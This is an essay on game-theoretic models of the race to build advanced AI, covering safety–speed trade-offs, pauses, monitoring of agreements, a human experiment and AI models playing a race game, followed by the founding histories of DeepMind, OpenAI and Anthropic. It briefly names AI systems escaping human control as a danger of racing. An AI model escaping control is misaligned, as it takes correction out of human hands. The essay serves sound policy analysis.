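When every team knows every capability, the leader chooses its safety level according to how close the runner-up is. If the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ (delta), the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by slightly more than Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *s* is the leader's safety level and *e* is enmity. The runner-up therefore stops trying to overtake once the leader's safety level is down to Δ/*e*. The smaller the gap, the more safety the leader has to give up to stay ahead. With two teams the gap averages one-third, so the chance of disaster is again 67 per cent when enmity is 1.

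Frontier developers today are somewhere between these cases, since they can try one another's released models but not the unreleased ones. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to reduce enmity by building trust, so their model is not a simple argument for secrecy.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Whether a promise to hold back can work depends on what each developer would do if it trusted its rivals. Game theorists distinguish two situations. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each party's best choice whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. The noisy diners described earlier were in this position.

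In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help and rabbits if the other probably won't, so hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both Nash equilibria. A promise to cooperate therefore only has to be believable to work, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma someone must be able to enforce it.

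In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Conitzer (2026) describes a meeting that October where people in AI safety disagreed about whether the decision to start recursive self-improvement is a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer finds that it depends on how the risks combine. Suppose that starting is worth 4 to the party that does so, and that each party that starts adds a risk that lowers everyone's payoff by 3. Each party then gains 1 by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, each ends up with 4 − 6, or −2. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that the first party to start lowers everyone's payoff by 6, and a second start adds no further risk. A party that starts alone gets −2, which is worse than the 0 it gets if neither starts, so each prefers to hold back if the other does. But if the other has already started, joining in gives −2 instead of −6. This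 is a stag hunt. Each party gets −2 in both games if both start, but only in the stag hunt could they avoid this by trusting each other to hold back.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely disaster must be for building superintelligence to be a worse choice than holding back when the rival holds back too. Let *W* be how much better winning is than a world in which nobody builds it, *D* how much worse a disaster is, and *p* the chance of disaster. If the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is negative when *p* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). The threshold is 10 per cent for someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad. Several heads of AI companies have given estimates at or above such levels, and the essay concludes from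 this that an agreement to stop is possible.

That conclusion may be too optimistic about the people in charge. The imaginary company head in the earlier example would launch at any risk up to 37.5 per cent. If two people like her run rival companies and the risk is 15 per cent, each will race whatever the other does. This is a problem for everyone else, but it poses no dilemma for them. They would prefer the race even to a pause, because whoever loses still benefits from the cures.

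### The case that racing hurts the racer

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that governments that think they are in a prisoner's dilemma have misjudged the payoffs. It starts with the usual view of a race between two countries and revises it in three steps. The payoff numbers only rank the outcomes in a country's order of preference.

| View of the race | Neither races | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
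|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

When all developers race, the outcome is worth less to each of them because the race could end in catastrophe. An AI system could escape human control, or a small group could use an obedient one to seize power. A country that was about to lose could start a war to prevent it. Solving alignment would remove only some of these dangers, and laws and treaties take time however fast the technology moves. Racing also leaves less time for alignment research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

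Racing alone is worth less to a developer if the winner might not gain the power to dominate everyone else. Dominating them could take a long lead, and a rival can shorten a lead by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centre that trains its successor. Recursive self-improvement might produce a longer lead, but it would also make humans more likely to lose control of the result.

The last step adds what countries could gain by working together, such as shared safety research and agreements that each side can check. Without those gains, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other country races. The game becomes a stag hunt only if successful cooperation makes mutual restraint more valuable, and whether countries can cooperate is the point in dispute. Still, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a strong case that a race is worth less, even to the likely winner,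 than its supporters think.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual case for racing is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a race believe, then a rival has a strong reason to attack before it arrives. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the country that starts a race may not win it. They think China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. If so, the United States could provoke the competition it fears.

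### The "suicide region"

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper from December 2025, the finance scholar David Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two countries are close to launching AGI. Launching costs *I*, and the AGI is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the country that launched it gains *V* and the other gets nothing. If it is not, both suffer a loss of *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

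Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected harm from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose that *I* is 1, π is 0.8 and *D* is 20. Leading is better than following if *V* is above 1.25, but a launch has a positive expected payoff only if *V* is above 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where countries launch even though they expect to lose. If *V* is 4, the leader's expected payoff is −1.8 and the follower's is −4. Doubling *D* to 40 leaves the lower limit at 1.25 and raises the upper limit to 11.25, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

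Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from striking first can expect to survive, so it has more reason to wait the more destructive the war would be. A country that refrains from launching AGI is not protected from its rival's launch. Tan concludes that even a serious accident would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. Amodei did cite the Hugging Face incident as a reason to slow down, so an accident can at least change what a leader calls for.

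### Why the two arguments disagree

The "suicide region" depends on the assumption that somebody is about to launch. If *V* is 4 and both countries wait, neither loses anything, which is better than −1.8. Tan compares leading with following and treats the rival's acceleration as given, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare racing with mutual restraint. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic.

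*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a model to show how the two arguments fit together. Suppose that being first to AGI is worth 10 to a country and being second is worth 2. If two countries develop it at the same pace, they have equal chances of being first, so each expects 6. A country that speeds up alone has an 80 per cent chance of being first and expects 8.4, a gain of 2.4. But if either country speeds up, both lose *c* from the added danger.

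If *c* is 2, a country that speeds up alone gets 6.4, more than the 6 it gets when both hold back, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, it gets only 5.4, so each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. But once one country has sped up, the other can raise its own payoff from 3.6 − *c* to 6 − *c* by doing the same. The gain is 2.4 whatever the value of *c*, so the danger cancels out, as it does in Tan's model.

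In practice, each side has to guess what the other will do. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will speed up is below 1 − 2.4/*c*. That threshold is 20 per cent when *c* is 3, so the country needs to be fairly sure that its rival will hold back. It rises to 80 per cent when *c* is 12, so the country needs to see only a little more than a 20 per cent chance of restraint. A worse catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier, unless each side is certain that the other will race.

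The danger also cancels out in Tan's basic model because a launch is equally risky whoever makes it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the winner's own precautions determine the risk, so the prospect of a worse disaster makes teams more careful. If they value a disaster at −1 instead of 0, the harm they expect from each cut in safety doubles. The two teams that accepted a 50 per cent chance of disaster would then take full precautions. Tan also considers a country that thinks it is safer than its rival. That country has an extra reason to launch first, which becomes stronger as the possible disaster gets worse.

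Tan's assumption is closer to the truth for companies than for countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems. By late 2026, the leading companies were clearly trying to overtake one another. But a company that expects its rivals to keep going may not know whether they would stop if it offered to stop too.

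### What the models leave out

All these models simplify the contest to a single prize. Real AI companies can prosper in second place and may learn from the leader's mistakes. A losing team's AI can also do harm. If that harm could be catastrophic, a developer has more reason to hold back even when a rival races, because a second developer adds to the danger.

Most of the models also treat the competitors as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the model by Armstrong and colleagues to two unequal countries, which either pause or race at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. It also allows the harm from a catastrophe to outweigh everything a country could gain by winning. Both countries pause if both dread a catastrophe enough, and both race if neither does, especially when they are level. In between, the result can be a stag hunt, where each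 country does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, or the leader can pause while the country behind takes the opportunity to race. Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a joint pause at present, but that it is growing as more people come to fear a loss of control.

In the simplest models of an AI race, each developer chooses its pace only once. Companies release new AI systems every few months, so they have repeated chances to change pace. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) mentions newer work in which rivals adjust their pace over time.

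Finally, no government sets rules in the basic models. Tan proposes that developers pay a large deposit before launching and forfeit it if they launch without an independent safety certificate. To remove the "suicide region" completely, the deposit would have to be twice the loss that a disaster would cause each side, which Tan admits nobody could pay if the loss were global ruin. He also suggests that the winner share the prize. If the follower received half, launching first would bring no advantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines a similar idea using the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a rival's success is less bad for a team that will share in it.

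In that model, a regulator's rule that both teams take full precautions would also work. Each team would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double from 0.25 to 0.5. Each would therefore want a rule that bound them both, although neither would follow it alone.

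## When rivals can slow down together

Unlike the teams in the one-shot race model, AI companies can respond to each other, so one might hold back as long as the others do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when this would be enough to restrain two firms that care only about profit, with no government to bind them.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

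At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (racing as fast as it can). A firm's capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, which neither firm can increase. The threshold represents how capable an AI system can be without danger, given the current state of alignment research and of the institutions that deal with AI.

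A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. Both firms then face a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. This rate stays the same or rises as the leading firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever was ahead. Pacing in this model means advancing at speed *g*, which keeps the leading system exactly on the threshold.

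Until a disaster happens, the first firm earns profit at the rate

exp(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂),

where *A*₁ is its own capability and *A*₂ is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at the rate α (alpha), and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β (beta). Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. The firm's payoff is the sum of its future profits, discounted at a rate *r* and weighted by the chance that no disaster has happened yet:

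*V*₁ = ∫ exp(−*rt* − Λ(*t*)) × exp(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂) d*t*

Here Λ(*t*) is the hazard that has built up by time *t*.

Suppose for simplicity that the hazard rate is a constant λ (lambda) whenever the leading system is above the threshold, and that the firms start level with each other and exactly on it. They could race together or pace together:

- If both race, each firm's profit grows at the rate α − β, but the hazard reduces its expected value at the rate λ. The net growth rate is α − β − λ.
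- If both pace, profit grows at only *g*(α − β), but there is no hazard.

Joint pacing is at least as good for both firms when *g*(α − β) is at least α − β − λ, which means

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth each firm gives up by pacing, so pacing is worthwhile when the hazard it avoids is at least as large as that growth. If the hazard rises with distance, the same condition applies to the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give a joint race the same value as the rising hazard does.

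With α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9, racing has a net growth rate of 0.1 and is worth 1/(3 − 0.1), or 0.345, times a firm's current rate of profit. Pacing has a growth rate of 0.5 and is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.40, times that rate. Each firm would be 16 per cent better off if both paced.

The condition is hard to meet with realistic numbers. If pacing together lowered each company's profit growth by 20 percentage points a year, the hazard would have to be at least 0.2 a year, which is an 18 per cent chance of disaster within twelve months. A 50 per cent chance spread evenly over a decade is a hazard of only 0.07 a year, which would not be enough. Jones's planner was more cautious because people also value their lives, whereas a firm in this model loses only its profits and so trades hazard against growth one for one. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms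 would pace more readily if they also cared about losses to society.

### Why both may race when both would rather pace

Even if both firms prefer pacing together, they may not do it. Whether they do depends on what each could gain by changing its speed while the other's stays the same. The possible hazards fall into three regions according to these gains.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Stable outcomes |
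|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1.0 | Only pacing |

When the hazard is low, a firm that races earns at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does. This is more than it would earn by pacing, so no promise to pace can last.

In the middle region, pacing can last because each firm knows that if it speeds up, the other will race too, and both will end up with the lower payoff. But a race can also last. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival's more capable system will create the danger anyway. A firm with a small lead can reduce it, but only until the rival catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts on the threshold and earns 35 per cent more than its rival. The race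 continues because the leader's payoff is slightly higher if it races at once (0.3448 times its current rate of profit) than if it paces until the rival draws level and then has to race anyway (0.3396 times).

When the hazard is above the upper limit, a leader gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never does. The leader's profit grows at *g*α − β while it paces and the rival races, compared with α − β − λ if both race. The first rate is larger when λ is above (1 − *g*)α.

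The middle region is a stag hunt. It is wider when β is large, because much of what each firm gains by racing is then taken from the other, and those gains cancel out when both race. Fierce rivals therefore have more to gain from an agreement, which can be worthwhile at a lower level of danger.

Faster progress on safety and greater patience also favour pacing. Making AI less dangerous at a given distance above the threshold discourages pacing by making racing more attractive. Firms that want to pace also have to start before they are too far above the threshold. Existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, and if safety research is far behind, the wait is long and risky. Beyond a certain distance, both firms do better to keep racing than to wait for safety to catch up.

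### Progress that a rival cannot see

So far, each firm has known exactly how capable the other is. To allow for unreleased models, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a system and releasing it. A firm that promised to pace can now race in secret until its rival sees the new systems. By then, its lead equals the delay multiplied by 1 − *g*. If the rival responds by racing too, the firm that cheated keeps the same lead until a disaster occurs.

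Pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a limit of about 0.6 units of time. A firm that raced unseen for that long would end up earning two and a half times as much as its rival. Above the upper hazard limit, firms can pace however long the delay is, and below the lower limit they cannot pace at all, so openness makes a difference only between the two limits. They suggest that companies could commit to revealing their progress before release, for instance by letting an evaluator such as METR follow their research from inside.

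Openness had the opposite effect in the model by Armstrong and colleagues because each team chooses only once. A team can use what it knows to win, but it can't respond to a rival's restraint. When firms can respond to each other, seeing a rival's progress also lets a firm slow down without fearing that it is being fooled.

The time available to respond to cheating may also shrink during a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan considers a pause between two countries, one of which starts six months behind. If only the leader stopped, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, twice its lag. Its progress would slow because at first 81 per cent of it comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, so after two years the follower could secretly catch up in only 5.7 months. The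 countries need ever closer monitoring to deter this, and after about 19 months in Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries could not sustain an agreement even at the start.

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, and both countries racing is also an equilibrium of this game. But a pause that limits training while chips pile up becomes easier to break the longer it lasts. Countries that continue safety research together can sustain the pause longer, for 25.5 months in the example, because an agreement that makes AI safer is worth more to both.

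### How fast companies race without a common rule

Gan also modelled three companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. They pass through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize. A company with a year's lead over two evenly matched rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with 33 per cent when all three are level.

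Gan compares this race with a rule that sets the same research share for every company to maximise their joint payoff. Neither the race nor the rule accounts for harm to anyone else.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
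| Common rule for three companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule is close to a halt, but AI still advances under it because the companies' computing power doubles every six months, growing almost 3,000-fold by the end. Few companies or governments would accept a delay of more than four years, so the last row may be more useful. A one-year delay there still cuts the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points.

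To explain the gap, Gan calculates how much a further month of delay must reduce accumulated hazard before each party accepts it. For small amounts, this reduction is roughly the drop in the probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, a month's wait is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.25 points, which makes up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing company requires 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 make up for the same delay in profits. Another 0.5 are due to an externality, because the company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates for the industry. The remaining 7.5 arise because waiting gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize.

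How much of the extra danger comes from the contest depends on which of the two causes is removed first. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves. If instead each company first had to count all the danger it creates, the chance would fall to 33 per cent, and ending the contest afterwards would account for only 39 per cent of the reduction. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the danger is willing to accept three times as much of it for the same improvement in its chance of winning. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the reduction.

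### What the model assumes

None of these figures is a forecast. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for American regulation whose figures are judgements rather than measurements. Gan also chose how strongly the market rewards a head start, setting it so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for profit-seeking companies to race at that speed towards a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, but it cannot show that the contest is that strong.

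They might also race because they think the chance is lower. At 25 per cent, the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44 per cent, so the externality matters more. Below about 12 per cent the calibration fails, because impatience and the externality alone would make companies go faster than the assumed speed. If the heads of AI companies privately share the median AI researcher's estimate of 5 per cent, they would race in this model even if coming first brought no special reward.

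The calibration fails in other cases too. If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, no reward for a head start makes a half share of computing power an equilibrium. Each month is then so dangerous that getting through the period faster has a safety benefit of its own, and a company whose rivals choose 50 per cent does better by going either much faster or much slower. The calibration also fails if a year's pause at the start would leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49 per cent, whereas Gan assumes the pause would cut it to 40 per cent. If safety research produced no knowledge, waiting would only lengthen the time spent with dangerous systems, so even the common rule would not slow anyone down.

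### One company's restraint, and the White House accord

If only one of the three companies adopts the common rule's 0.06 per cent, its rivals slow down a little, from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That 18-point drop is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds all three. It would still be a lot for one company to achieve, but most of it follows from the assumption that each company contributes a third of the danger. In Tan's model of the "suicide region", where the danger is the same whoever launches, one company's restraint would achieve nothing.

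*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise by six AI and chip companies in September 2026 to audit their safety work. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model the companies gain as much from racing as before. They also offset some of the extra safety by going faster. If audits led every company to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, racing companies would raise the share they use for capability from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent. Under a common rule on speed, the same increase in safety work would reduce it to 4 per cent.

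In Gan's model, only a company's own incentives or a rule on speed can change its pace, so it follows almost directly that the accord would not slow the race. The model leaves out the possibility that auditors might find something alarming enough to make a company stop. The estimate of how much safety companies would give back by going faster is more informative, and it agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's result that less danger makes racing more attractive.

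Companies in this model would also slow to the pace of the common rule if each published all its findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each company's research would speed up its rivals' systems as much as its own, so each would face the full danger its work creates. In reality, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

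### People playing the race

These models assume that decision-makers calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave by pairing participants recruited online as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 point for the round if both chose safe development and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

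Unsafe moves created a risk that the winner, or both players in a tie, would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The loser faced no such risk. A player who had chosen unsafe every time faced the maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and one who had done so half the time faced half that risk.

A typical race should last nine rounds. Two players who always chose safe would earn 59 points each on average. Two who always chose unsafe would each earn 68 before any setback, so they could expect 61 points at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent. At 60 per cent, both players would do far better if both stayed safe. But a player who stayed safe against a rival who always chose unsafe would earn only about 5 points, so choosing unsafe was still the better reply to such a rival.

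Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. The 338 participants in the main analysis chose unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict their play. The researchers later added the 10 per cent group, which chose unsafe 64 per cent of the time. This difference is statistically significant but not very secure, because the new group took part months later and 69 per cent of it came from South Africa, compared with 34 per cent of the other participants.

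The researchers found no effect where they expected one, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. The odds that a player's next move would be unsafe more than doubled if the rival's last move had been unsafe. People who started with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe moves later. In the regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allowed for differences between pairs, the effect of the rival's last move was less than half as large and just short of significance. Some of the apparent copying may have come from pairs in which both players were bold.

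The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded players' first moves. Across all situations, players who were behind were on average no more likely to choose unsafe than players who were ahead.

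The risk in this game was also private, in that an unsafe player could ruin only their own result, whereas in the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh a disaster strikes everyone. A rival's recklessness could hurt other players only by making them lose the race. The experiment therefore shows something about how people respond to competition when they bear the risk themselves, but it does not test whether a shared danger can lead rivals to slow down together.

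### AI models playing the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven AI models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 73 to 83 per cent for the three Gemini models. Each model tended to repeat a few patterns of play, while people used all the patterns the researchers identified.

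Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90. This is close to what evolutionary game theory predicts. In a simulation where players copy whichever strategies earn most, 99 per cent of moves are unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 98 per cent at 60 and 2 per cent at 90. People's choices changed far less with the risk.

The results are weak evidence of how AI systems would run a real company. Telling a model to act as a cautious or a bold executive changed its share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. When Pham and colleagues tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time.

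### When fear holds rivals back

As in the one-shot games, fear of a disaster restrains a company only if slowing down makes the disaster less likely. Slowing down has that effect if the company's rivals will slow down too, or if the company is in the lead and its own systems are the main source of danger. Two executives with the same estimate of the risk can therefore act differently, depending on what each expects the other to do.

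Players in the experiment hardly distinguished between a 60 and a 90 per cent risk of losing everything, but they did seem to respond to what their rivals had just done. If AI executives are at all like them, seeing a rival hold back may influence them more than being persuaded that the danger is greater. Strangers playing for £2 tell us little about people with billions of dollars and possibly their lives at stake, so this is only a reason to doubt that better risk estimates would be enough to make companies slow down.

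In Fudenberg and Koh's example with the small lead, slowing down is worth trying if the leader sees more than about a 17 per cent chance that its rival will join in. If the leader paces until the rival draws level and the rival then keeps racing, the leader ends up 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start. If the rival paces as well, the leader ends up 7 per cent better off. In the one-shot game by Abraham and colleagues, a country could need to be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival would join in. Fudenberg and Koh's leader needs less trust because it can start racing again if the rival does not respond. But a leader loses more by waiting when its lead is larger. If it earns more than about 2.4 times as much as its rival, it would do better to keep racing, even if it were certain that the rival would pace once they were level.

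## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

A company in the lead has reason to slow down only if it thinks its rivals might slow down too. Many people in AI instead expect somebody to finish the technology whatever they do. Some use this as an excuse to carry on, since they think refusing would change nothing. Others see it as a mission, because they believe that if somebody is going to build it, careful people should build it first.

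The argument is best known from Hinton's departure from Google. Fortune (2023) quotes him as telling the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." By calling it an excuse, he partly conceded that it did not justify much. Musk, who had once called AI "far more dangerous than nukes," was less apologetic in June 2025. He said he had been dragging his feet, but then decided that AI was happening whether or not he took part, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

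Yudkowsky and Soares quote Musk in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to their book, and describe how an OpenAI researcher who sees the danger might reason. He might think that OpenAI would carry on without him, that Google would carry on if OpenAI closed, and that by staying he earns a six- or seven-figure salary in the meantime. They think this reasoning explains only part of what people do. They give more weight to engineers' optimism and to how hard it is to feel, rather than merely say, that everyone might die.

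### How replaceable is one person?

If one of two equally good applicants turns down a job at an AI company, the other takes it and the work goes on at much the same speed. For a junior engineer, the excuse that someone else will build it anyway may therefore be close to the truth.

The excuse that someone else would have done it fits Hinton badly. He spent decades on a method that few others believed in, so nobody was ready to take his place. In 2012 he and two students auctioned their services. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google won with a bid of $44 million, after Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind had all made offers or bids. Companies don't pay $44 million for three people if they can easily hire others who are just as good. The salaries at today's frontier developers weaken the excuse for the same reason. But the auction also supports Hinton a little,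 because with so many companies already after the technology, his refusal would probably have delayed it rather than prevented it.

A person who leaves can also add to public discussion of AI's risks. Hinton left so that he could speak freely, and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger to put a public number on the risk. Someone whose work makes no difference to the outcome may still share the blame for it, just as few people would acquit a getaway driver because the gang had a second driver available.

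### Three companies founded by worried people

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. TIME describes their mission as developing AGI and using it to solve humanity's problems. Legg once put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". According to Metz and colleagues, the founders believed that they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks.

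DeepMind's founders needed money, and Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm put in £1.4 million. Musk invested after Hassabis pointed out that superintelligent machines could follow people to Mars. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. But once the largest companies began bidding for researchers, he decided he had to sell. He and his co-founders turned down a bigger payout from Facebook because it would not agree to a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Google accepted both conditions and paid $650 million.

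The sale put DeepMind under Larry Page, who would soon quarrel with Musk about human extinction. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, and the staff would earn start-up money if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints it in full.

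Altman promised in the same email that the project would comply with and "aggressively support" all regulation. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows that a month later he was planning a public letter on regulation, but thought it best to hold it until the laboratory was under way. In November, in an email OpenAI later published, he proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

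When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding in December 2015, it argued that once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for all above its own interest. It hoped to become that institution. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the press release the same day. In that version, OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website has "as possible" instead of "as is possible safely".

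Altman wanted to be first mostly because he cared who would own the technology. Musk felt the same. In a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the company won. In September 2017 OpenAI's co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". But Musk wanted control of a new company they were planning, and they thought it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose to. They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had been driving their decisions. Musk left in early 2018, and by 2019 the non-profit had a for-profit company beneath it and a billion dollars from Microsoft.

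Dario Amodei, who was leading OpenAI's work on language models, disliked the Microsoft deal. He and some colleagues tried to persuade the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. In 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company that fears AI should build it. Many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models prove very dangerous, somebody has to produce convincing evidence of it, and Anthropic expects that to require large models too. Anthropic acknowledges a difficult trade-off. Safety research that needs the most capable systems can speed up the arrival of dangerous ones, but a laboratory that is too cautious could end up studying systems far behind the ones that matter.

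Not everyone who feared AI accepted this reasoning. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI existed that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to make AI systems ever larger. This is their own account, published after events had made the advice look wise, but it fits what they were saying in public at the time. However, Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel had helped to launch the first of the three companies.

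### What a careful company changes

In his email, Altman moves from the thought that nobody can stop AI to the question of who should build it first, without considering delay. Even if AI is inevitable, it could arrive in 2030 or in 2040, and researchers could learn a good deal about alignment in those ten years. A developer that joins the race can affect how safe the winner is, but also when AI arrives and how much other developers rush.

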